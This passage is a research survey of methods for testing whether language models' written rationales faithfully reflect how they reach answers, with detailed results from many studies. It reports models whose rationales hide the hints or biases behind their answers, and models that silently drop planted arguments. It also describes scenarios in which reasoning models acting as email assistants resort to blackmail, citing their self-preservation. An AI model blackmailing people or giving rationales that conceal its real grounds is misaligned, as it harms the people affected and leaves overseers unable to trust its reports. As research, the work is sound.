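| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
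| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the last three tests. How much the model relied on its rationales did not track how much they improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, it relied on them more than it did on any other test except AQuA, but gained only one point of accuracy. On HellaSwag, it relied on them moderately, and they lowered its accuracy.

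Dots in place of a rationale did not raise accuracy, and on some tests they slightly lowered it. Paraphrased rationales worked about as well as the originals on almost every test. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither extra computation nor hidden information in the wording explained why rationales helped. Both conclusions rely on average accuracy, which can hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions. They also concern one model from 2023, before long rationales shaped by reinforcement learning became common.

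### Mediation analysis

Changing the rationale measures the effect of the mediated path but not the direct path. Mediation analysis, a method from causal statistics, measures both. Let P(I, R) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads input I and rationale R. I₀ and R₀ are the original input and rationale, I₁ is an altered input, and R₁ is the rationale for I₁.

indirect effect = P(I₀, R₀) − P(I₀, R₁)

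direct effect = P(I₀, R₀) − P(I₁, R₀)

Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.80 when only the rationale is swapped and to 0.30 when only the input is changed. The indirect effect is then 0.10 and the direct effect is 0.60, so most of the input's influence on the answer bypasses the rationale.

The two effects need not add up to the effect of changing both. If the probability falls to 0.05 when the input and rationale change together, the total effect is 0.85, not 0.70, because when only one was changed, the other still partly supported the original answer. The results also depend on the replacements. Changing the question drastically but the rationale only mildly will make the direct path look stronger.

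Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this method to twelve models. They had GPT-4 alter each question, then discarded poor alterations by hand. For example, a question about whether Poseidon resembles the god Vulcan became one about Neptune. In the original rationale, Poseidon and Vulcan govern different elements, while in the new one, Poseidon and Neptune both rule the sea. Pairing the Vulcan question with the Neptune rationale gives the indirect effect, and pairing the Neptune question with the Vulcan rationale gives the direct effect.

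Paul and colleagues measured the effects as percentage-point losses in accuracy rather than as changes in the probability of the original answer. The table gives some of their results for StrategyQA and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Source of rationales | StrategyQA: indirect / direct | GSM8K: indirect / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | itself | 40.0 / 22.2 | 21.0 / 30.0 |
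| ChatGPT | itself | 15.3 / 9.1 | 56.3 / 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 16.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 / 25.0 | 27.5 / 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 / 30.5 | 1.4 / 36.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | GPT-4 | 36.9 / 35.7 | 31.2 / 12.2 |

Most of these models depended more on the rationale than on the question in mathematics, where the written steps hold intermediate results. On StrategyQA, the balance varied. Paul and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between outputs, may discourage faithful reasoning. The results for the chat version of Llama-2 fit that suggestion, but ChatGPT's results on GSM8K are evidence against it. ChatGPT's indirect effect on those problems also fell from 65.6 points with two reasoning steps to 21 with six.

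Accuracy doesn't capture an effect when the new rationale moves a model from one wrong answer to another. On a third task, causal understanding, smaller models performed close to chance, so neither effect could be large. GPT-4's indirect effect on GSM8K was low for a different reason. Paul and colleagues found that it treated the altered steps as incorrect and then produced correct ones, so it was not ignoring the rationale.

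### Training a model to follow the rationale

Paul and colleagues then built FRODO, a pipeline of two small models trained to strengthen the indirect effect. Its second model reads the question as well as the rationale. GPT-3 supplied the training material, which included correct rationales and counterfactual ones that lead to a different answer. The first model learned to prefer the correct rationales. The second learned from three losses, two of which are

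L(correct) = −log p(correct answer given I, correct R)

L(counterfactual) = −log p(other answer given I, counterfactual R)

The second loss penalizes a model for ignoring the rationale. Suppose a model always gives the correct answer to a yes/no question a probability of 0.9, whatever the rationale. Its first loss is only 0.11, but its second is 2.30, because it gives the other answer a probability of just 0.1 even when the counterfactual rationale supports that answer. The model can lower both losses only by changing its answer with the rationale. The third loss is meant to make the correct answer score clearly higher after the correct rationale than after the counterfactual one.

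The comparison model was fine-tuned on GPT-3's rationales without these extra losses. With a three-billion-parameter version of T5, FRODO raised the indirect effect from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities relate. Removing the counterfactual loss lowered these figures to 34.6 and 28.7. Accuracy also rose by 3.9 to 17 points on four datasets.

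The improvement in the answer's dependence on the rationale is partly expected, since the test closely resembles the training. It also concerns only the second model, which learns to follow any argument it receives, even a bad one. None of its losses measures whether the first model's text describes why that model favoured an answer. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their causal measure does not evaluate a model's real internal reasoning.

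### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Deleting a sentence from a rationale leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model may reconstruct what is missing. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore alter the model instead of the text. They split a rationale into sentences and, for each sentence, train a separate copy of the model to assign lower probability to that sentence's content words. The training changes only layers that earlier research had identified as storing facts. Each copy then answers the question without writing a rationale.

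The rationale passes if at least one copy gives a different answer. A second, graded score applies to each sentence:

score = p(original answer before unlearning) − p(original answer after unlearning)

If unlearning a sentence lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.35, for instance, the sentence scores 0.45.

The result is meaningful only if unlearning removes the target without damaging the rest of the model. With Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, the probability of the target sentences fell by 43.2% on average, while 98.3% of answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

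Across four models and four datasets, between 22% and 71% of rationales passed. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text did. On ARC Challenge, unlearning changed 39.6% of Llama-3-8B's answers, while inserting a mistake changed 16.2%. Tutek and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound on faithfulness. When an answer doesn't change, the rationale may be unfaithful, but unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another valid route to the answer.

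A rationale can also pass by accident, because it passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. If unlearning a sentence disturbed an unrelated answer 3% of the time, a five-sentence rationale would pass by accident about 14% of the time, assuming the accidents were independent. The score also depends heavily on how well the unlearning works (the correlation is 0.935). Tutek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the rationales are generally faithful, though more forceful unlearning could also do more collateral damage than their checks detect.

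Unlike the other tests, this one shows that the model's answer drew on knowledge that the rationale states, which is closer to explanatory faithfulness. It cannot show that the written text influenced the answer, because the altered model answers without a rationale. Tutek and colleagues also restrict the test to questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a rationale, which excludes those where writing one changed the answer. People's ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer hardly correlated with its unlearning score (0.15), so plausibility was again a poor guide to faithfulness.

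Sun and colleagues examined how far such tests agree by training models to do well on one and scoring them on the others. Training for one text alteration improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training for the unlearning test improved scores on the text-based measures more often, in 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 comparisons respectively. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a single "faithfulness score" depends heavily on which alteration was used.

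### Planted mistakes in reasoning models

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied the inserted-mistake test to reasoning models. Its benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They kept only cases where the planted argument supported a different answer than the model's unaltered reasoning did.

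A model passes an item if it meets three conditions:

1. Its normal output is coherent, meaning that its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same answer or the text explains any change.
2. Its output after the planted argument is coherent in the same sense, so if the model departs from that argument, it must identify the flaw.
3. Either its new reasoning or its new answer differs from the one in the normal run.

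Twelve open models passed 50.3% of the time on average, ranging from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models did not reliably score higher. The larger Qwen3 model did much better than the smaller one, but gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5% and the smaller gpt-oss model scored 32.1%. Accuracy had no significant relation to the score once Han and colleagues accounted for differences between models and tasks. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score, from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

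Many failures were *silent corrections*, in which the model abandons the planted argument without pointing out what was wrong with it. For gpt-oss-20b, 88% of the breaks in coherence after planting came at the point where the model took over from the planted text. In other models, the breaks came later. For a version of Qwen-32B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 63% came between the reasoning and the explanation that followed, so a reader would find reasoning for one answer and an explanation of another.

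Some of these cases are not really corrections. In the example that Han and colleagues print, a seller advertises an auction "without reserve" and withdraws a piano after a single low bid. The planted argument supports the option that the seller may reject any bid, but gpt-oss-20b continues for a few lines and chooses the option that the seller may withdraw goods until the sale is complete. Both options appear to be wrong. The output is unfaithful by this test because the model switches options without explaining why, whether or not the new option is right.

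The third condition creates a problem for the opposite kind of case. In one mathematics item, a model normally answers that the shortest distance is 4. The planted argument gives 16, the square of the distance. The model writes that the answer should be the distance, not its square, and returns to 4. It corrects the mistake openly and accurately, but the formula marks the output as unfaithful because neither the reasoning nor the answer differs from the normal run. Any output that meets the first two conditions and fails only the third must be of this kind. Han and colleagues attribute 54% of failures in mathematics and 51% in code to the third condition, so the low pass rates in those areas (28% and 24%) may partly reflect models that caught the mistake and explained it.

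The planted arguments were also weakest in code and mathematics, and weak arguments are easier to reject. Human reviewers approved them in only 13 of 20 judgements for code and 15 of 20 for mathematics, compared with 98 of 100 for the other five areas.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

Most of these tests treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model did not use its rationale. This inference may be wrong if the altered text is unlike anything the model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Thought Branches*, using two scenarios in which reasoning models, acting as a company's email assistant, may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models or taken from the same model in another context had almost no effect on the decision.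 When they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept one that expressed the same thought, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the harmful behaviour disappeared.

Handmade edits can therefore understate how much a model depends on its reasoning, at least in decisions like these. The problem is extreme for commercial models because outsiders usually cannot write into their reasoning. Han and colleagues had to present the planted argument as an earlier turn in a conversation, and GPT-5.1 often treated it as somebody else's work and criticised it. GPT-5.1 passed 13% of the mathematics items, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers left both results out of their main comparison.

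Deletion has a related weakness, since the model may write the same thought again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues kept deleting the repeated thought until it stopped reappearing. Sentences that formed a plan were hard to eliminate and had relatively large effects when removed. Statements about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival came first, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the decision. This is better evidence than a single deletion could give that a stated reason had little influence, although Macar and colleagues present it as a null result and not as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

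Even when an edit is realistic, a model may be right to ignore it, just as a careful person who finds a false step in an argument doesn't accept the conclusion. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates cases where the text after the error justifies the model's return to its original answer from cases where it doesn't, and reports evidence that different mechanisms produce them. On this view, a test should check how the model returned to its answer as well as whether it did. RFEval's second condition does this, but its third condition partly undoes the benefit.

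Easy questions also make the results harder to interpret, because a model that can answer without a rationale is less likely to depend on one. Lanham and colleagues compared answers with and without rationales for models of different sizes. On seven of their eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They then gave the models sums of two to 16 numbers, to control the difficulty, and found that answers changed less often for larger models and easier sums. A low rate of changed answers may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, and the rate on a fixed set of questions will tend to fall as models improve. A fair comparison would use questions that each model gets wrong without a rationale.

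### When the rationale matters but leaves something out

A changed answer shows that the model used the rationale, but the rationale may still omit whatever shaped it. Macar and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 exam questions to which they added a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each question, they chose a rationale in which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model the first sentence of that rationale, then the first two, and so on. From each point, they had the model complete the reasoning 100 times.

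The more of the rationale the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint affected which facts the model chose, how it presented them and how readily it reconsidered. The word "Wait", which often introduces a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and think it is closer to a genuine but biased argument than to a justification composed after the fact.

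They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name. On average, the sentences in the rationales accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names typical of Black women and of White men, although this mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Some of those sentences, such as ones calling the applicant overqualified, pushed the model towards a rejection. A test that edited them would show that the rationale influenced the decision, but a rejected applicant who read the rationale would learn nothing about the name's effect.

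## Do the answer and the rationale come from the same computation?

An answer-first model such as WT5 writes its answer before its rationale, so editing the rationale cannot change the answer, and researchers need another way to test whether the two are connected. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for *label–rationale association*, meaning that the same parts of the input and the same internal computation produce both. Without this association, a model's rationales might occasionally match the grounds of its decision by luck, but they could not be faithful.

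Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests and ran them on T5-Base models trained to write an answer and then a rationale. They used e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E (v1.0 offers three choices per question, v1.11 offers five). Both tests need a score for the rationales, which is the difference in accuracy between two further models:

rationale quality = accuracy(IR→O) − accuracy(I→O)

This measure resembles the gain underlying LAS, but the models predict the dataset's correct answer instead of the explaining model's answer, because under heavy noise the explaining model often produced no answer they could predict. On CoS-E v1.0, human rationales score 21.26 points. The T5 model's rationales score −6.21 even when no noise is added to the input, since a rationale for a wrong answer can mislead the model reading it.

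### Adding noise to the input

T5 turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. For the first test, *robustness equivalence*, Wiegreffe and colleagues added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to every embedding. They raised the variance step by step and recorded how many answers changed, the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the rationales. They counted answer and rationale as associated if both began to fail at the same level of noise. If one fails while the other is unaffected, they cannot be strongly associated.

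For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" at every variance up to 15. The rationale's wording changed, but it always supported that answer. At a variance of 20, the output was a jumble that ended "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 25 it was mostly quotation marks.

The averages followed the same pattern. On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. On v1.11, most answers changed between 10 and 20, and rationale quality was again lowest at 20. Most e-SNLI answers changed between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the model passed the test on all three datasets.

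### Masking the words that matter

The second test, *feature importance agreement*, checks whether the input words that matter for the answer also matter for the rationale. It measures importance with gradients. Before a model picks an output token, it gives each candidate a raw score, the logit. The gradient shows how much the chosen token's logit would change if an input embedding changed very slightly. For input token i, the attribution adds up these effects over all the output tokens k:

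a(i) = Σₖ ‖∇ᵢ ℓₖ‖₁ = Σ(k in answer) ‖∇ᵢ ℓₖ‖₁ + Σ(k in rationale) ‖∇ᵢ ℓₖ‖₁

Here ℓₖ is the logit of output token k, ∇ᵢℓₖ is the gradient of that logit with respect to the embedding of input token i, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If an embedding had three numbers and the gradient were (0.4, −0.3, 0.1), that output token would contribute 0.8. A plain sum would give 0.2, because positive and negative values partly cancel, and it worked less well in practice. If the answer has two tokens that contribute 0.8 and 0.6, and the rationale has ten that contribute 0.1 each, the input token's attribution is 1.4 for the answer and 1.0 for the rationale.

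The rest of the procedure, called Remove and Retrain, has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens of every input by their attribution for one output, such as the answer.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model on the masked data and measure the damage to the other output, in this case the rationale.
4. Compare it with a model trained on data in which the same share of tokens is masked at random.

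Retraining lets the model adapt to the gaps, so the remaining damage should come from the missing information. The random control is necessary because removing any 30% of a question does some harm.

Wiegreffe and colleagues first confirmed that the attributions were informative. Masking the tokens important for the answer reduced answer accuracy more than random masking did, and masking those important for the rationale did the same to rationale quality. They then measured how masking the tokens important for one output affected the other. On CoS-E v1.0, masking the tokens important for the rationale reduced answer accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the tokens important for the answer. Masking the tokens important for the answer reduced rationale quality more than random masking did on CoS-E v1.0, CoS-E v1.11 and e-SNLI. They concluded that the model passed this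 test too on all three datasets.

The test for agreement was lenient, because any notable difference from random masking in one direction counted as agreement in that direction, and there was no set threshold for "notable". The rationale score is also hard to interpret. It rises again when rationales become so bad that the model reading them stops using them, so damage puts the score below the random control up to a certain point and above it after that. It is also unclear which tokens are important. A common variant of the method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, did about as well in the initial check, but the two methods shared only 17% of the tokens in their top 10%.

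### What a pass shows

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and the tests as a sanity check.

Strong noise may disrupt any two outputs at once. Accuracy in the first test eventually fell to zero, well below chance, because the model stopped writing the word "explanation" between the answer and the rationale, and any answer without this separator counted as wrong. On a question about communicating with a boss, the output at a variance of 20 still began with the correct answer, "transfer of information", but lacked the separator. The test was therefore partly measuring the model's failure to follow the required format. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a similar problem in a newer model, Gemma-2. Replacing the decisive words of a statement reversed the model's preference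 between two answers, whereas Gaussian noise led it to give both about the same probability. The noise had disrupted the model's ability to do the task without removing any particular reason for the answer.

The results are also averages. If 40 of the 100 answers and 40 of the 100 rationales fail at the same noise level, the curves look the same whether or not the failures occur on the same items.

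A model that invents a reason for a settled answer could pass as well. Cheah and colleagues describe answer-first explanation with two equations, which in the notation used here are

O = f(I, U₁)

R = g(I, O, U₂)

U₁ and U₂ stand for hidden influences such as the model's biases. The rationale depends on the answer as well as the input, so anything that changes the answer can change the rationale, even if f and g have nothing else in common. One CoS-E question asks where a man who wants air conditioning while he watches the game will probably install it. The model answered "house" until the variance reached 20, when it switched to "movie theatre" and explained that "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie". The rationale changed with the answer, but it seems very unlikely to describe how the model chose.

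The rationale score makes the answer and rationale more likely to look associated because it measures how well rationales point to the correct answer. When noise or masking pushes the model to a wrong answer, a rationale composed to fit that answer also scores lower. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect either bad rationales or bad answers.

Masking is also a weak test because answering a question and explaining the answer usually require the same words. If two separately trained networks produced the answer and the rationale, they would share no computation, yet removing the key words would probably harm both outputs. A single network may also use the same word differently for each output. In WT5's bowling item, masking "napping" would probably damage both outputs even if the model had chosen the label from that word alone and produced the rationale by comparing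 the sentences.

Failing either test would not prove that a rationale is unfaithful. Noise probably disrupts a sentence of a dozen words more easily than a choice among three labels, so an accurate rationale could break down before the label changes. Faithfulness requires the label and rationale to be associated, but it is less clear that associated outputs must resist noise equally well.

### Comparing what each output draws on

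Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, also found these tests too loose, and criticised design choices that Wiegreffe and colleagues had neither justified nor varied. Their main, broader argument was that most faithfulness tests measure *self-consistency*, because they change the input or the rationale and check whether the outputs still fit together. A model could keep its answers and explanations consistent while computing them along separate pathways, or contradict itself while using the same parameters for both. In their view, a model that passes might be faithful, or the tests might not have included an edit that would show it isn't.

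In one study, eight existing tests disagreed widely when run on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 items per task. For Llama-2-7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. This disagreement shows that the tests do not measure a single property. They are still informative, because an inconsistency can reveal an unfaithful rationale, and an answer that follows an edited chain of thought is evidence that the model used it.

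Their own measure, *CC-SHAP*, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the rationale. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. To find a token's contribution to an output, the method shows the model different subsets of the other tokens, with and without that token, and averages the change in the output's probability. A 20-token question has over a million subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample 41 of them. They divide each contribution by the total of the absolute contributions, average over the tokens of the output, and compare the two resulting lists:

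CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance(answer contributions, rationale contributions)

The score is 1 when the lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Suppose three input tokens contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to the answer. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 to the rationale, the score is 0.98. If they contribute 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the score drops to 0.38, because the rationale relies most on the third token, which counted slightly against the answer.

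For rationales written after the answer, average scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.26. These models therefore used the input quite differently when answering and when explaining. Chat versions of Llama-2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions. Parcalabescu and Frank regard CC-SHAP as a step towards the model's internal workings but classify it as a measure of self-consistency. CC-SHAP compares which words matter, and a model can rely on the same word for different reasons.

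Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested faithfulness metrics on explanations whose faithfulness they could control. They edited a model's knowledge so that, for example, one version gave Berlin as the capital of France and another gave London. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first. A good metric should score the faithful explanation in each pair higher, and a random metric would do so half the time.

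CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher 47% to 56% of the time on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which used analogies, it did so 35% of the time for one model and 90% for the other, but the edits for that task often failed. It did better than the other metrics for explanations written after the answer, partly because those metrics give yes-or-no results that often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The pairs are especially hard for CC-SHAP because the words of the question may contribute in nearly the same way to two sentences that differ only in naming Berlin or London, even though only one states what the model "believes".

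### Patching internal states

Yeo and colleagues compared answers and rationales inside the network, using a technique called *activation patching*. It requires three kinds of run. The clean run uses the original input. The corrupted run replaces a few words so that the correct answer changes. The patched run repeats the corrupted one but inserts a single internal state from the clean run, at one token position and one layer of the network. The effect of that state is

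effect = p(original output in the patched run) − p(original output in the corrupted run)

If the original answer has a probability of 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after a state is patched, that state has an effect of 0.40. Repeating this for every position and layer produces a grid of effects for the answer, and a second grid is produced the same way for the rationale. *Causal Faithfulness* (CaF) is 1 minus the cosine distance between the two grids. Unlike CC-SHAP, which records only which inputs matter, CaF also records where in the network they matter.

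The experiments used base and chat versions of Gemma-2 in three sizes on CoS-E, e-SNLI and ComVE, a task of recognising statements that defy common sense. The models always gave the answer before the rationale. Each cell gives CaF first and CC-SHAP second.

| Model | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.08 / 0.65 | −0.06 / 0.82 |
| 2B chat | 0.25 / 0.74 | 0.11 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.98 |
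| 9B base | 0.18 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.47 |
| 9B chat | 0.39 / 0.89 | 0.41 / 0.91 | 0.40 / 0.91 |
| 27B base | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.34 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.82 |
| 27B chat | 0.37 / 0.15 | 0.39 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.76 |

The chat version scored higher on CaF than the base version in all nine comparisons. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' additional training, but the prompts also differed: those for the base models included three worked examples, while those for the chat models included none. CaF rose with size among the base models but not consistently among the chat models. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the answer and the rationale matched more closely in which tokens mattered than in which layers mattered. One would expect this if a model often uses the same words for both but processes them differently.

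The two measures sometimes disagree completely. The 2B base model on ComVE has a CC-SHAP score of 0.82 and a CaF score just below zero. Yeo and colleagues blame CC-SHAP, which gives the model incomplete inputs unlike its training data. In a check on ComVE, they replaced the words that determined the model's answer. Shapley values ranked those words above the rest in only 12% of cases, whereas activation patching did so in nearly 95%. The comparison favours patching, though, because restoring the internal state of a replaced word largely restores the word itself. CC-SHAP scores also vary widely between studies. On e-SNLI they range from 0.37 to 0.91 in this study but from −0.11 to 0.18 for the models Parcalabescu and Frank tested.

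More basically, it is hard to know how much agreement to expect from a rationale unrelated to the model's grounds. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) addresses this by starting each question with a cause that the experimenter controls, a sentence reporting that an expert chose a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their later explanations rarely mentioned the expert, but the computation that produced those explanations might still have used the cue.

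Eftekharizadeh tested this by copying internal states from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained. This moved a measure of the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all the effect therefore came from inserting states from another run, whatever cue they carried, so it is weak evidence of a shared computation.

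Finding the cue inside the network was no better evidence that the explanation depended on it. In all three models, a linear method could recover almost perfectly which option the expert had named, but erasing that information changed the explanation at most 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. In the model with the largest effect, the same procedure fitted to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed one version of the test, but the edits used on it were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits.

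Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments have not established that the explanations use the cue. That caution is justified because each edit removed a single direction from a single internal state, so the cue could have reached the explanation by another route. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that methods that look inside a model usually depend on assumptions about which internal states matter. Still, the copying experiment shows why a CaF score of 0.4 is hard to interpret alone. It would be more informative when compared with the score for a rationale written to defend a different answer.

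### Internal agreement with the wrong text

If internal agreement is desirable, developers could train for it directly. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried this with a method they call *verifier-coupled reasoning*. A model's output contains a rationale followed by a claim that a program can check, such as whether a proof is valid. During training, a small classifier reads the average of the model's internal states over the rationale and tries to predict the correct claim. Its error becomes part of the training loss:

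L = L(text) + λ₁ · L(claim) + λ₂ · L(consistency)

The last term pushes the model to carry the information behind the claim in its internal states while it processes the rationale. In an artificial task, this made the claim depend on those states. When the researchers replaced them with states from another example, the claim followed the replacement 73% to 89% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained without the term.

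They then had models explain short computer programs and make 12 claims about each, including the type of algorithm and how its running time grows. The classifier recovered the correct claims from the rationale's internal states with 98.6% accuracy, up from 28.6% without the consistency term. The explanations were fluent but wrong. For a selection sort program, a model correctly claimed that running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". It also described a cipher as a palindrome search, and a test for prime numbers as a binary search. In a controlled rerun, explanations stated the correct running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possibilities.

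This is possible because the internal states over a piece of text can hold information from anything earlier in the input, including the program, regardless of what the text says. Increasing the weight λ₂ from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the prose. The classifier was right every time after the first round of training, so the consistency term had almost no error left to correct. That term also never scored the words themselves.

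The mismatch was partly deliberate. Ananthula and Kumarappan had trained the models on programs paired with explanations of other programs, so these results do not show how often ordinary training produces such rationales. They also use "unfaithful" to mean only that the prose and the claim describe different algorithms, and they did not trace what caused the claims in this experiment. The experiment does show that the rationale, which is all a reader sees, can be about the wrong program even when the internal score is nearly perfect.

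## Does the rationale name what would change the answer?

If a rationale correctly states the grounds for an answer, changing those grounds should change the answer, and changing anything else should not. Researchers can therefore test whether a rationale is faithful by editing the question and running the model again. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal states, and it also works on models that give the answer before the rationale.

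### Rationales that contradict each other

An early version of this approach searched for questions that would lead a model to contradict itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, used a pipeline trained on e-SNLI whose second model sees only the rationale. They wrote contradictory versions of each rationale by deleting "not" or by moving its parts into a template for another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". A separate model, trained to generate a hypothesis from a premise and a rationale, then proposed a hypothesis that might lead the pipeline to produce the contradictory version. An attempt counted as a success only if the pipeline wrote one of those versions word for word.

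One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that he is outside in the snow, the pipeline predicted "entailment" with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis was only that he is outside, it predicted "contradiction" with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside." Starting from 9,824 test items, Camburu and colleagues found 540 distinct contradictory pairs, and they estimate that about 443 of these involve realistic hypotheses. They found none when they searched by hand.

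A contradiction between two rationales doesn't show whether the fault is in the rationales or in the process that produced the answers. Suppose a model explains one answer about an image by saying there is a dog in it, and another by saying there isn't. Camburu and colleagues point out that the model may have detected the dog the first time and missed it the second, in which case both rationales accurately describe a faulty process. Their own pipeline could well have worked this way, because its second model derived the label from the rationale. The false claim about snowboarding probably did lead to the wrong label.

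### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, made the test more specific by inserting a word or short phrase into the question. If the answer changed, they checked whether the rationale for the new answer contained any of the inserted text. In one e-SNLI item, a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", since not all men are tall. When the hypothesis described a blue suit, the answer became "contradiction", but the rationale was "A man is not a tall person." It didn't mention the colour, the only thing that had changed.

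The models were T5 versions of the four designs that Hase and colleagues compared. Some insertions were random adjectives and adverbs, and others came from a model trained to find text that would change the answer. The highest failure rate came from a pipeline on CoS-E. Insertions changed its answer on 67% of items, and its rationale omitted the inserted text in 88% of those cases, or 59% of the whole test set. On e-SNLI the highest rate was 37%. No design was consistently the most faithful.

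These percentages depend on the number of insertions tried. Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 32 per item and counted the item if any of them exposed an omission, so trying more would probably have raised the percentages. They warn against reading the totals as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They also acknowledge that an inserted word can change an answer by shifting the model's attention to other words, though they expect this to be rare. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses this measure, with 20 insertions per item written by a GPT model.

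Atanasova and colleagues also rebuilt questions from the rationales. In one example, the hypothesis was that people outside a building were having a chat before going into the work building. The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment". The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the original answer, which probably depended on the work building. Using this test, they found unfaithful rationales for 23% to 40% of items on ComVE.

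### Hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the *hint test* in 2023. Its usual form has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Add a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor would choose it.
3. Ask again, and keep the item only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check the new rationale for *disclosure*, meaning any acknowledgement that the hint influenced the answer.

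Turpin and colleagues tested a less direct hint by giving models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for a new question and to write a chain of thought defending it, without mentioning the pattern.

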